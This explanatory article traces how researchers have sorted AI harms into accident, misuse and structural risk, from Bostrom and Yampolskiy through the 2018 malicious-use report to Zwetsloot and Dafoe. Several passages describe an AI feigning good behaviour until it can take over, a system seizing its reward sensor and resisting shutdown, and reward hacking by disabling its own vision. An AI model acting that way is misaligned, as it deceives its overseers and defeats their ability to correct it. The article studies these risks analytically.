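# Accidents, misuse and structural risk: the three-way classification of how AI can cause harm

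## How dangers from AI were sorted before 2019

Researchers and policymakers sort the ways artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm into three categories: accident, misuse and structural risk. Accident risk comes from AI systems behaving in ways their makers or users did not intend. Misuse risk comes from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Structural risk comes from the incentives and conditions under which people build and use AI, and it covers cases where no single person, company or machine could remove the danger by behaving differently. The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed this third category in February 2019 because they thought the first two were incomplete. By then, people had been classifying the dangers of AI for most of two decades.

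A single death can fit several categories. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash can be explained by a person's bad conduct, because the safety driver, whose job was to take over when the software failed, was not watching the road. (A hacker who steered the car would have been malicious rather than careless, but the explanation would still be that a person behaved badly.) It can also be explained by a technical failure, because the car did not recognize a pedestrian in time to stop. A third explanation, compatible with the other two, is that companies were competing to bring driverless cars to market, so each had a reason to test on public streets early to avoid falling behind.

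The person, the machine and the competition are each a possible *risk source*, meaning whatever a danger arises from. The *proximate cause* is the last step in the chain of causes leading to the harm. In Tempe, it was the failure of both the car and its driver to brake. Competition between companies comes much earlier in the chain, so people who look only at the proximate cause will miss it.

Writers can sort dangers by cause, meaning their source, or by harm, meaning the kind or amount of damage that follows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, has separate headings for the causes of risk and its severity. Other writers separate the two less clearly, and even the term "risk source" is sometimes used loosely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies it to the philosopher Toby Ord's list of natural, nuclear, biological and environmental hazards,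 unaligned AI and unknown future risks, which are names of subjects more than of causes. Knowing the size of a harm helps in deciding how much to spend on preventing it, but deciding where to spend the money requires knowing the source.

### Sorting by how the story ends

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by the harm they would do, beginning with a grid of six boxes. The grid combined scope, meaning how many people are at risk, with intensity, meaning how badly each of them would suffer. Scope could be personal (one person), local (a group) or global (all of humanity), and intensity could be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom called global, terminal risks existential, because they would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth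 or permanently cripple its potential.

He then divided that last category into four outcomes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach "posthumanity", his word for a later and much more capable stage of civilization. In a "shriek", they reach it, but in a form that achieves only a small part of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization gradually loses everything we value.

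AI appears in two of the four categories. A badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) counts as a bang if it kills everyone and as a shriek if it takes over and carries out its faulty goals, even if the programmers made the same mistake in both cases.

Bostrom's 2002 classification already distinguished, indirectly, between accident and misuse as causes of harm. He defined a bang as the result of "either an accident or a deliberate act of destruction", and he gave separate entries to the deliberate and the accidental misuse of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). He also included competition, but under *deliberate misuse*. There he described two roughly equal states with nanotechnology, each of which has overwhelming reasons to keep arming and, once a crisis comes, to strike first. They build up weapons until war breaks out. The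 "misuse" label fits this scenario poorly, because nobody in it needs to be malicious.

A few pages later, Bostrom partly conceded the point, writing that the line between the accidental and the deliberate "can become blurred". He gave the example of nuclear technology, which could in principle be used only for reactors, which cannot destroy the planet. In practice, states also build weapons with it, an arms race follows, and arsenals on hair-trigger alert create a risk of accidental war. Such a war would be an accident in the ordinary sense, but the arms race would have created the conditions for it. Bostrom also described a race to colonize space, which he listed under "whimpers", but he gave competition no heading of its own.

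Other writers distinguished more sharply between intended and unintended harm. The astronomer Martin Rees, in the book *Our Final Hour*, divided the dangers that people pose into terror and error. The essay *Error and Terror* explains that the two can do equal damage and differ only in what the person responsible intended. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, built a more general account on this pair, in which a dangerous technology leads to catastrophe only through a suitable agent, who acts by error or terror. On this account, an arms race can be analysed only as a series of individual decisions. By 2023 the phrase was familiar enough for Natalie Jones to call a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* "Beyond 'Error and Terror'".

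### Sorting by how a machine becomes dangerous

Writers who dealt only with AI tended to start from the machine itself. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace this to the 2000s, when researchers began to model an advanced AI as a rational agent that picks whatever action best serves its goal. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence tasked with making paperclips that converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it. When the imagined danger is a single all-powerful machine, the obvious questions are what is wrong with its goals and how they got that way.

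In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, used a table to sort the ways a system can become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause. The first three of its four causes are external to the system. The fourth, "independently", covers changes that the system makes to itself. The examples below are all his.

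| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A military builds robot soldiers or cyberweapons | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | Astronomers extract an unfriendly AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A self-improving system develops aims of its own |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses the sign of a goal, and a system meant to cure cancer maximizes it | The system misinterprets a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly | An advanced system feigns good behavior until it can take over |

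The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of published AI risks, later reused much of this scheme, so it matters what the columns contain. Yampolskiy used "Environment" for miscellaneous cases to do with the system's surroundings. The cases he put there are physical or strange: signals from space, random searches through possible minds, manufacturing defects and cosmic rays. He did not include market pressure or military rivalry, although these are also surroundings in the everyday sense of the word.

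Yampolskiy's paper touches on structural risks only briefly. One sentence in the "independently" column says that a group of AIs working together may be dangerous even if each one is safe, which is very nearly a statement of structural risk. Yampolskiy also warned that wars between AIs could be extremely dangerous for humanity. He observed that a human still approves each decision to kill with a military drone, but that militaries could remove this limitation at any time. He did not discuss what might push them to remove it, such as an enemy whose drones react faster. He focused on intent, and thought that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind, since its maker can build in all the other faults as well.

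One of Yampolskiy's entries shows the limits of his table. If the Islamic State built an AI to enforce its version of Sharia law, people in the West might consider it malevolent, and the Islamic State might think the same of a Western AI that enforced liberal democracy. Yampolskiy listed this under mistakes, but both machines would work exactly as their designers wanted. The problem is a conflict between groups, for which he had no column. He did warn that many problems would fit more than one column.

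Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wanted something more useful for decisions. Their paper *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers draw to analyze the safety of nuclear plants. The disaster is at the top, and the events that could produce it are below. An AND gate means that all the events beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The engineer then looks for the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the disaster, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls minimal cut sets.

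Barrett and Baum's tree has six conditions near the top, and all six must hold for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe:

1. AI that improves itself can in fact reach superintelligence.
2. Someone builds the "seed" AI that starts the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

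Blocking any one of the six events is enough to prevent the catastrophe. Further down the tree, most of the gates are OR gates, so any one of several causes is enough to produce the event above it. For example, a method of making the AI's goals safe can fail because nobody tries it, because the theory behind it is wrong, because the programmers implement it badly, because an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. Every event in the model is either true or false, because its authors did not think anyone could yet assign defensible probabilities.

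Competition appears twice in the paper. A rival team is one of the possible adversaries, along with a rogue employee, a misguided governing body and another AI. The paper also mentions that a race between projects could be a reason to launch earlier, and hence to prefer a safety method that doesn't require a mathematical proof first. Neither passage addresses how a race would affect the tree as a whole. Teams in a hurry are more likely to skip safety work, rely on a half-finished theory and do without containment, so a race makes several failures more likely at once. Estimating the probability of each failure separately and multiplying the results would therefore underestimate the probability of them happening together.

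Barrett and Baum combined the fault tree with influence diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing alters the chances of another. They drew arrows from remedies, for instance from review boards to the kinds of research a board might stop. They could just as easily have drawn arrows from "race between projects" to half a dozen failures. They did describe their selection of arrows as illustrative.

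### Making room for several actors

By 2018 competition was getting more attention. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, objected that most discussion assumed an AI would escape from makers who wanted to confine it, when they might choose to release it. Sotala listed five reasons they might do so, the first being economic benefit or competitive pressure. In one scenario, companies and governments gradually hand over functions to AI systems because they benefit from doing so, despite knowing the risk, until the machines make all the decisions. In another, several AIs turn on humanity early, despite poor odds of success, because each expects a rival to act first if it waits. Competition explains much of what happens in these scenarios, though Sotala still treated it as one of several explanations for how an AI gets loose.

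Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger went further in May of that year with *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. Its large table has rows for the power of the AI, from the narrow systems of 2018 up to an AI that spans a galaxy. The columns are for agency, meaning whose failings and decisions bring about the catastrophe. Turchin and Denkenberger took error and terror from Torres and added the person who "rationally" accepts a small chance of disaster for private gain, like the owner of an AI company who puts profit before safety. They put "rationally" in quotation marks because such people ignore how many others are taking the same gamble. They also added a column for the interaction of many agents, as in an arms race or a tragedy of the commons, where people ruin a shared resource by each taking what suits them.

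For this column, they stated explicitly that perfectly rational agents can lock themselves into a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone, even if everyone would be better off if they all changed. They wrote that rules for the whole of society may prevent this, but regulating any one agent will not. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a very similar argument nine months later.

They estimated how tight a race might be by assuming that about 100 teams are trying to build an AI with general human-level abilities, and that they all succeed within the same two years, at evenly spaced times. A new success would then come about every seven days. That may be too little time for the first AI to secure a lead, and the first launch would provoke rivals into launching systems that were not ready. The inputs are guesses, but the first launch would provoke rivals even if the exact number of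 days were different.

Yet when Turchin and Denkenberger turned to prevention, they went back to looking for a single culprit. They granted that accidents combine errors at several levels (missing regulation, shortsighted managers, programmers and operators). But they held that most accidents have one main contributor whose failure or malevolence is the direct cause, and that most prevention effort should go there. For the Uber crash, they thought it clear that the software needed to get better at recognizing pedestrians. Shortly before, they had used the same crash as their example of human error, with the inattentive safety driver at fault. They named two different culprits for one crash in the same paper, so the "main contributor" is probably less of a fact about the crash than they assumed.

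Ben Garfinkel treated competition between states as a separate category in a 2018 talk in London to effective altruists, people who try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) examined three reasons for working on AI. The first was instability, because countries would compete for the economic and military benefits of AI, and shifts in power, weapons that favor attack or misjudgment could then lead to war between great powers. Garfinkel also put terrorism, which others count as misuse, under instability. The second was lock-in, the chance that early decisions about AI persist for centuries. The third was accidents with systems that are hard to make safe.

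He had different doubts about each of the three. Hardly anyone had studied whether AI would be destabilizing, and a mid-sized war might have little effect on the very long run. The published scenarios for catastrophic accidents relied on toy examples and on one system suddenly becoming far more capable. He did not consider how the cases might affect one another. If rivalry leads developers to skimp on testing, it causes some of the accidents as well as the wars, and the case for worrying about it is stronger than his first heading alone would suggest.

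That link was already known. In his slides *Governing the AI Revolution*, from about 2017, Dafoe quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, on the need to avoid a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening". But Dafoe still organized his own list of extreme challenges by topic, including job losses, monopolies, surveillance, nuclear stability, military advantage and accidents.

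The people who drew up these schemes knew about races, and several described them well, but almost all of them sorted dangers by who or what went wrong. In a race, it may be that nobody did anything wrong, because each side is doing what makes sense in its position. Bostrom classed his arms race under whatever came closest to a culprit, Yampolskiy spent only one sentence on groups of AIs, and Barrett and Baum treated competitors as adversaries. If something must have gone wrong, then either somebody meant harm or something failed. A widely read 2018 report on the malicious use of AI dealt only with the first possibility, and engineers working on AI safety had by then taken up the second.

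## The view that harm comes from bad intent or faulty systems

When an AI system does serious damage, most people will assume that somebody misused it or that it did something its makers never wanted. Much of the work on AI risk in the 2010s rested on the same assumption, although hardly anyone defended it at length. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety research, was already pairing intentional misuse with catastrophic accidents in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

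Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the same funder, describes both in more detail. Misuse begins when AI speeds up the development of a very powerful technology, and terrorists, authoritarian rulers or other people seeking power get hold of it. Accidents begin when a system pursues the goal its programmers wrote down instead of the one they intended. Karnofsky's example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A capable enough system might correctly solve the problem as written by finding the sensor that measures its reward, setting it permanently to the maximum, and then trying to stop anyone from switching the system off or changing the sensor back. Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident very likely, because he expected people to take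 precautions, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify working on the risk.

### The case for two categories

The main argument for stopping at two categories is that they cover the causes people can act on. The last step before any harm is something a person or a machine does, and an investigator can usually find out what it was. Earlier causes are harder to identify because there are more of them and each contributed to many other things. Somebody can also be held responsible for the last step, whereas nobody can be prosecuted for an earlier cause such as an arms race. A court can punish an attacker, and a manufacturer can recall a faulty product or pay for the damage.

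Separating bad intent from faulty systems is also useful in practice, because they call for different work. The threat of punishment won't fix a faulty system whose designers meant well. If a user wants to hurt people, making the system follow that user's wishes more faithfully doesn't prevent the harm, and may even give the user a more dependable weapon.

Competition is the obvious difficulty for this view, but a defender can reply that a race hurts nobody until a hurried team releases a system that fails or a frightened government orders an attack. Karnofsky treated racing in roughly this way. In his discussion of accidents, he warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might take too few precautions. On this reading, a race makes accidents more likely without being a separate kind of risk, much as ice on a road makes crashes more likely. The reply is fair, but it may still be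 worth reducing competition directly, just as cities salt icy roads because that is often cheaper than making every driver more careful.

Harms without a clear last step are harder to fit into this view. If AI gradually replaces drivers and factory workers, many people could end up poorer even if every employer acts legally and every machine works as intended. Karnofsky put such cases under a third heading, "other risks", for changes that come from the widespread use of AI. He expected to give them less attention because he thought they would probably develop slowly enough for people to respond, and were less likely to be globally catastrophic and somewhat less neglected. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the funder's page on its grants in this area, has a similar leftover category, "harmful societal effects", after misuse and accidents.

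Karnofsky used the two categories, accidents and misuse, to set priorities and never claimed that they covered everything. His reasons make sense for unemployment but fit an arms race poorly, because a war that breaks out in a crisis is neither gradual nor mild.

### Accidents as an engineering problem

A month after Karnofsky's essay, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a technical definition of accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined them as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" in AI systems used in the real world. It also gave a looser definition, in which a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". The shared vocabulary was probably no coincidence, since four of the paper's six authors were friends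 and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy, according to Karnofsky's note on the paper, also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

Both versions of the definition depend on what the designer wanted, so an accident can happen without anything breaking. For example, Karnofsky's system that takes over its own reward sensor has no defective part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) also uses "accidental" for harm that nobody intended, including harm from systems that carry out their assigned task effectively.

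Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by the point in the design process where things went wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **The objective is wrong.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and nobody told it that vases matter (a "negative side effect"). Or its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision ("reward hacking").
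- **The objective is right but too expensive to check often.** The robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can only occasionally ask people what belongs to them.
- **The objective is right but the learning goes wrong.** While experimenting with ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Or it learned its trade on factory floors, and uses cleaning materials that damage an office.

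Each of these is a research problem that an engineer could begin to test in a laboratory, as Amodei and colleagues intended. They thought public discussion of accidents had focused too much on superintelligence, which led to needless speculation, and that researchers could make more progress by studying practical problems in the machine learning of the time. They listed the use of AI to attack people and AI's economic and social consequences as separate topics for other researchers.

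The paper comes close to those other topics in one passage, where Amodei and colleagues noted that side effects are a stand-in for what people care about, which is negative externalities, or costs that fall on others. Economists usually respond to externalities with taxes, rules or liability, so that whoever causes the cost has a reason to avoid it. Amodei and colleagues instead looked for a way to make a robot understand other people's interests and avoid harming them. That might protect the vase, but it would not help if the robot's owner knew about the cost to others and preferred to save money.

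The word "accident" also appealed to people outside AI research. Its supporters argued that it put many events on one scale, from a self-driving car crash to a badly designed superintelligence. People who thought superintelligence was science fiction could still agree that the smaller accidents needed work. Officials could raise the possibility of a very large accident without anyone picturing an evil robot, since an accident doesn't require malice.

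Supporters also compared AI with older kinds of engineering. People who build cars talk about preventing car accidents, and rarely about "car risk", which might also include air pollution or the damage cars did to an economy that ran on horses. Supporters saw this narrowness as an advantage, because engineers then knew which events they were responsible for preventing. But the word "accident" leaves out harms such as exhaust fumes, which have shortened a great many lives in ways that investigating crashes would not reveal.

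Some critics of the word "accident" objected that it suggests a single departure from normal working, while the systems they feared would do harm by working normally. Others thought that people would take it to mean robots bumping into furniture, and that research funding would be allocated based on that misunderstanding. The formal definition addresses the first objection, since it covers a system that does its assigned job too well, but most people who hear the word won't have read the definition.

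Real cases are also less tidy than examples about an imaginary robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems to real uses of AI and focuses on aspects of those cases that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

### Misuse and the 2018 report

By early 2017, nobody had surveyed deliberate harm from AI as a whole. On February 19 and 20 of that year, Miles Brundage, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chaired a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks, and the participants then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and then defenses. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that the subject needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures looked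 useful and feasible.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) wrote a draft, sent it to everyone who had attended and to outside experts, and published the result in February 2018 as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to Cussins's *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (2018). They included Dafoe, Garfinkel and Yampolskiy, as well as Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also worked on the accident paper, so the groups that wrote about accidents and misuse overlapped.

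Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use "loosely", as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". The harm must be deliberate, but it only has to be harm from the victim's point of view. This partly solves the puzzle of Yampolskiy's machine, which one side considers malevolent and the other considers good. The definition can apply to a government that uses AI to watch its critics, even if the government believes it is protecting the country. Malicious use is only the clearest part of misuse, however. Brundage and colleagues left out unintentional misuse, such as algorithms that treat some groups unfairly, because it had already received more attention.

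They considered only technology that already existed, at least as an early demonstration, or that might plausibly exist within five years. They divided the possible attacks among three domains, and acknowledged that a single attack could belong to several:

- **Digital security:** attacks on computer systems and the data they hold, such as automated hacking.
- **Physical security:** attacks on people or infrastructure, for example with drones.
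- **Political security:** attacks on a society's ability to hold truthful and free public debate and to make policy legitimately, through surveillance, tailored propaganda or faked video.

One of their physical scenarios also features a cleaning robot. An attacker buys the same model that a ministry in Berlin uses, hides a bomb inside it and sends it into the ministry's parking garage at night, where it follows the other robots indoors. It sweeps corridors and collects litter until it recognizes the finance minister, then drives over and explodes. In the accident paper, the robot breaks a vase because its designer described the job badly, whereas the Berlin robot does exactly what its owner wants. A better-specified objective would prevent the accident but not the attack, which is a clear reason to treat accidents and misuse as separate categories.

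Brundage and colleagues predicted three changes in the threats that people face, unless defenses improved:

1. Existing threats would expand. More people would be able to carry out a given attack, more often and against more targets.
2. New threats would appear. Attackers could imitate a particular person's voice, or steer a swarm of drones too large for human pilots. They could also exploit weaknesses in their victims' own AI, for instance by altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it.
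3. The typical attack would change in character. It would be more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace to its source, and it would more often exploit flaws in AI systems.

The best-developed example is phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to get information or money. In ordinary phishing, the attacker sends much the same message to huge numbers of people, nearly all of whom ignore it. In spear phishing, the attacker picks a valuable target, studies the target's friends and colleagues, and writes a message that one of them might have sent. This works much better, but it takes skilled labor, so attackers had to choose between sending a generic message to many people and a convincing one to a few.

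A calculation with invented numbers shows why automation removes that choice. A message is worth sending if the chance that it works, multiplied by the gain when it does, exceeds the cost of preparing it. Suppose a tailored message takes $50 of somebody's time and works once in ten attempts. The attacker then needs to make more than $500 from each success, and will leave most people alone. If software can prepare an equally good message for five cents, the threshold drops to 50 cents, and almost anyone with a bank account becomes worth attacking.

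Brundage and colleagues reached the same conclusion without the numbers. They expected attackers to send tailored messages in bulk and to become less selective about their victims. They also expected new attackers, since a person might no longer even need to speak the victim's language. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had provided early evidence that the method could work by building a system that wrote tweets to match each user's interests and got many users to click on a link. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack by criminals or governments that had used AI, though they noted that such attacks would be hard to tell apart from human work or simple automation.

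Their four recommendations were fairly modest:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
2. AI researchers should take seriously that others can turn their work to harmful ends, let this affect what they study, and contact the people concerned when they foresee a harmful use.
3. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of such problems. One is "red teaming" from computer security, in which experts attack their own organization's systems to find the weak points.
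4. A wider range of people should take part in the discussion.

### What the report on malicious use left out

Brundage and colleagues thought attackers were only part of the problem, and they were unusually explicit about what they left out. They excluded indirect threats to security, such as those that might follow from mass unemployment or other second- and third-order effects of AI on society. They also excluded "system-level threats", which arise when actors who mean no harm interact. For example, competing groups might cut back on safety to gain an advantage, in a "race to the bottom", or conflicts might spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act faster and faster. They called these threats "real, important, and urgent" and asked for further study.

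They made the same exclusion when discussing politics. They left out the concentration of data, corporate and state control of the technology, and its effects on employment and equality, though they accepted that all of these would affect political life.

A report on attackers can reasonably limit itself to intentional harm. But the race to the bottom and the runaway conflict also fit poorly into the accident paper, since both can happen when each machine does what its designer wanted. Someone who read the two documents as the standard accounts of bad intent and faulty systems would have found races mentioned but left for others to examine.

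In the 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues nevertheless gave "misaligned incentives" as part of the reason people fail to use existing defenses. When a company leaks personal data, for example, the people harmed usually can't improve its security. They added that international competition could discourage governments from developing and releasing defenses. In both cases, a company or government can make attacks easier without intending harm.

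Dafoe and Garfinkel co-wrote a document that described system-level threats as urgent but excluded them from its scope. Within a year, Dafoe and Zwetsloot wrote a reply that gave those threats their own category.

### How the forecasts turned out

The report's five-year forecast period ended in February 2023. Official assessments of cyber attacks are a good test of its forecasts about digital attacks, but a much weaker test of those about drones and propaganda.

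In January 2024, nearly a year after the window closed, the expected surge was still largely a forecast. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that month that AI would almost certainly make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging over the following two years. In May 2025 it wrote that AI would almost certainly "continue" to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, which implies that AI was already doing so. *AI is set to supercharge cyber threats by 2027*, a summary of the 2025 assessment in Startups Magazine, reported that generative AI was making phishing more convincing and lowering the barrier to entry for cybercrime. This is very close to what Brundage and colleagues had predicted for spear phishing.

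The agency's view in 2026 also supports their prediction of expansion. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), attackers' goals were unlikely to change much, but the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations were highly likely to rise. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* lists the affected areas as ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), the exploitation of software flaws, and social engineering (tricks such as phishing).

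The prediction of new threats was less accurate, at least for cyber attacks. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported his concern that attackers could now find and exploit old weaknesses on an enormous scale. His remark was about breaking into computers, so it is not evidence against the forecasts about imitated voices or swarms of drones.

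Flaws were turning up faster. According to Martin, large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Experts had not seen a matching rise in the number that attackers exploited. That may change, since the NCSC thought it highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. A month after making that forecast, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Brundage and colleagues seem to have been right about how AI would help attackers, but to have expected the full effect several years too early.

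Their forecast that attacks would become harder to trace is difficult to judge. Hostile states were behind 75% of cyber attacks on British infrastructure, according to the head of the NCSC in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (June 2026), so investigators could evidently still tell something about where attacks came from. But the figure covers all attacks, whether or not they used AI, and it is easier to blame a state than to identify the people who carried out the attack.

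Brundage and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run, since both can use the same tools. That judgment has held up well. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* describes the search for software flaws as useful to developers and attackers alike. The British government used AI systems to search its own networks and found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. The British agency expects defenders to keep the advantage because they control the systems under attack and can change them, but only if they invest in making those changes.

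The agency's explanation of why organizations might not invest is about money and has little to do with attackers. Horne said that organizations had spent decades "doing tech on the cheap" by keeping outdated systems running and putting off upgrades. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that the industry knew how to build secure products but that the commercial incentives to adopt them were too weak. A criminal who breaks in through an old flaw directly causes the damage and deserves the blame, but the flaw was still there because many organizations had each found it cheaper to leave it alone. The British government now plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause.

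## The view that incentives and surroundings are a third source

The organizations that left old security flaws unrepaired meant no harm, and their computers mostly worked as designed. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that causes of this kind need separate attention. Lawfare, a website about national security and law, published the article on February 11, 2019. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

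Zwetsloot and Dafoe had two complaints about sorting AI risk into accidents and misuse. One was that it draws attention to the proximate cause, the last step before the harm. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the guilty. The chain of causes is often much longer, and there may be better chances to prevent the harm earlier. This is mostly a complaint about habits of thought, because someone who uses the two categories can still ask why an engineer was in a hurry, as Karnofsky had done when he warned about institutions racing each other.

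Their other complaint is that a technology can do great damage while it works as intended and nobody uses it maliciously. Some historians think railways did this in 1914, when interlocking timetables put pressure on governments to mobilize their armies all at once. Someone looking only for faults and bad intentions would have found nothing to fix in the railways. If AI can do harm in the same way, then the categories of accidents and misuse leave some dangers out altogether.

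Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the word "structure" from social science, where it means the environment and incentives in which people act, as opposed to "agency", which is what people themselves choose to do. They suggested asking several questions about any new technology:

- Does it make defensive and offensive actions look alike, so that others can't tell who is aggressive?
- Does it create abilities that have both good and bad uses and that spread easily?
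- Does it leave people less certain about one another's plans, or more likely to misread them?
- Does it give people new ways to profit at the public's expense, or to make a system perform better by making it less safe?
- Does it make a competition look more like one in which the winner takes everything?

None of these questions is about who is to blame. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this approach a "structural perspective" and offered it as a complement to the accident and misuse perspectives. Later writers disagreed about whether structure is a separate kind of risk.

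### The single-agent test

People usually think that misuse could have been prevented by changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, and an accident by a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that in both cases a change in one agent's behavior would have made the harm much less likely. They started instead from the assumption that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same whatever any one agent did. The single-agent test is whether changing the behavior of one person, organization or system would much reduce the risk.

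They compared such situations to an avalanche. One skier may set it off, but if the slope is steep and heavy with snow, another skier or a gust of wind would probably have done the same before long. It may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep.

The article contains no numbers, but an invented example shows when the assumption holds. Suppose ten companies are developing a dangerous technology, and each independently has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Each company has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, so the chance that all ten avoid it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 89%.

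| Change | Calculation | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ | 89% |
| One company stops | 1 − 0.8⁹ | 87% |
| Five companies stop | 1 − 0.8⁵ | 67% |
| All ten continue, but each company's risk falls to 5% | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 40% |

Any of the ten companies could truthfully tell a critic that withdrawing would do little to reduce the danger. The danger would fall more if all ten continued under conditions that made each one safer than if half of them stopped. Such conditions might include a safety law that applies to everyone, or a market in which a company loses less by coming second.

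The result depends heavily on how the risk is spread. Suppose one company has an 87% chance of causing a disaster, and the other nine have a 2% chance each. The total risk is still 89%, but it falls to 17% if the reckless company stops. In that case, an investigator would be right to look for a culprit, and a general inquiry into incentives might waste time.

The size of each company's risk also matters. If each of the ten companies has only a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%, and it falls to 8.6% if one company withdraws. That removes about a tenth of the risk. In the original example, one company's withdrawal removed only about 3% of the risk, because another company would probably have caused a disaster anyway. The assumption that one actor makes little difference is therefore most accurate when there are many similar actors and each is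 quite dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it was true of "many situations", but did not try to show how many.

Real competitors also respond to one another, so their risks aren't independent. One company's withdrawal reduces risk by more than the amount shown in the table if it lets the rest slow down, but not at all if a newcomer takes the company's place and hires its staff.

The test is also unclear about who counts as an agent. A legislature is a single organization, and it might cut the risk from 89% to 40% on its own by passing a safety law. Taken literally, the test would then imply that the danger wasn't structural. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe named legislatures, agencies and courts as the institutions that usually change structural pressures within a country, so they can't have meant to count them as agents. The test makes more sense if it covers only the people, companies and machines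 that might cause the harm, and leaves out whoever makes the rules for them.

### How AI and its surroundings affect each other

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that AI and its surroundings influence each other. AI can change the conditions in which people make decisions, so that even competent and well-meaning leaders feel pressure to make costly or risky choices. The best-developed case in 2019 was nuclear deterrence, but they also listed several economic ones, including monopoly, job losses and the erosion of privacy.

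Monopoly is a good example because it can come about through ordinary good business. In a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe described how this might happen. A company that already has customers collects data from them and uses it to improve its algorithm. The better service attracts more customers, who supply more data, while a newcomer has to start without that data. The leading company can also grow cheaply, because a digital service costs very little to provide to one more person.

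Even if every customer picks the best product and its maker keeps improving it, the market may still end up with one or two sellers. Dafoe used Google, Facebook and Amazon as examples of this mechanism, which isn't unique to AI, and claimed that AI would spread it to more of the economy. He thought governments might respond by protecting their own AI companies, as they had once protected oil companies and car makers, and that this could undo some of the free trade of recent decades.

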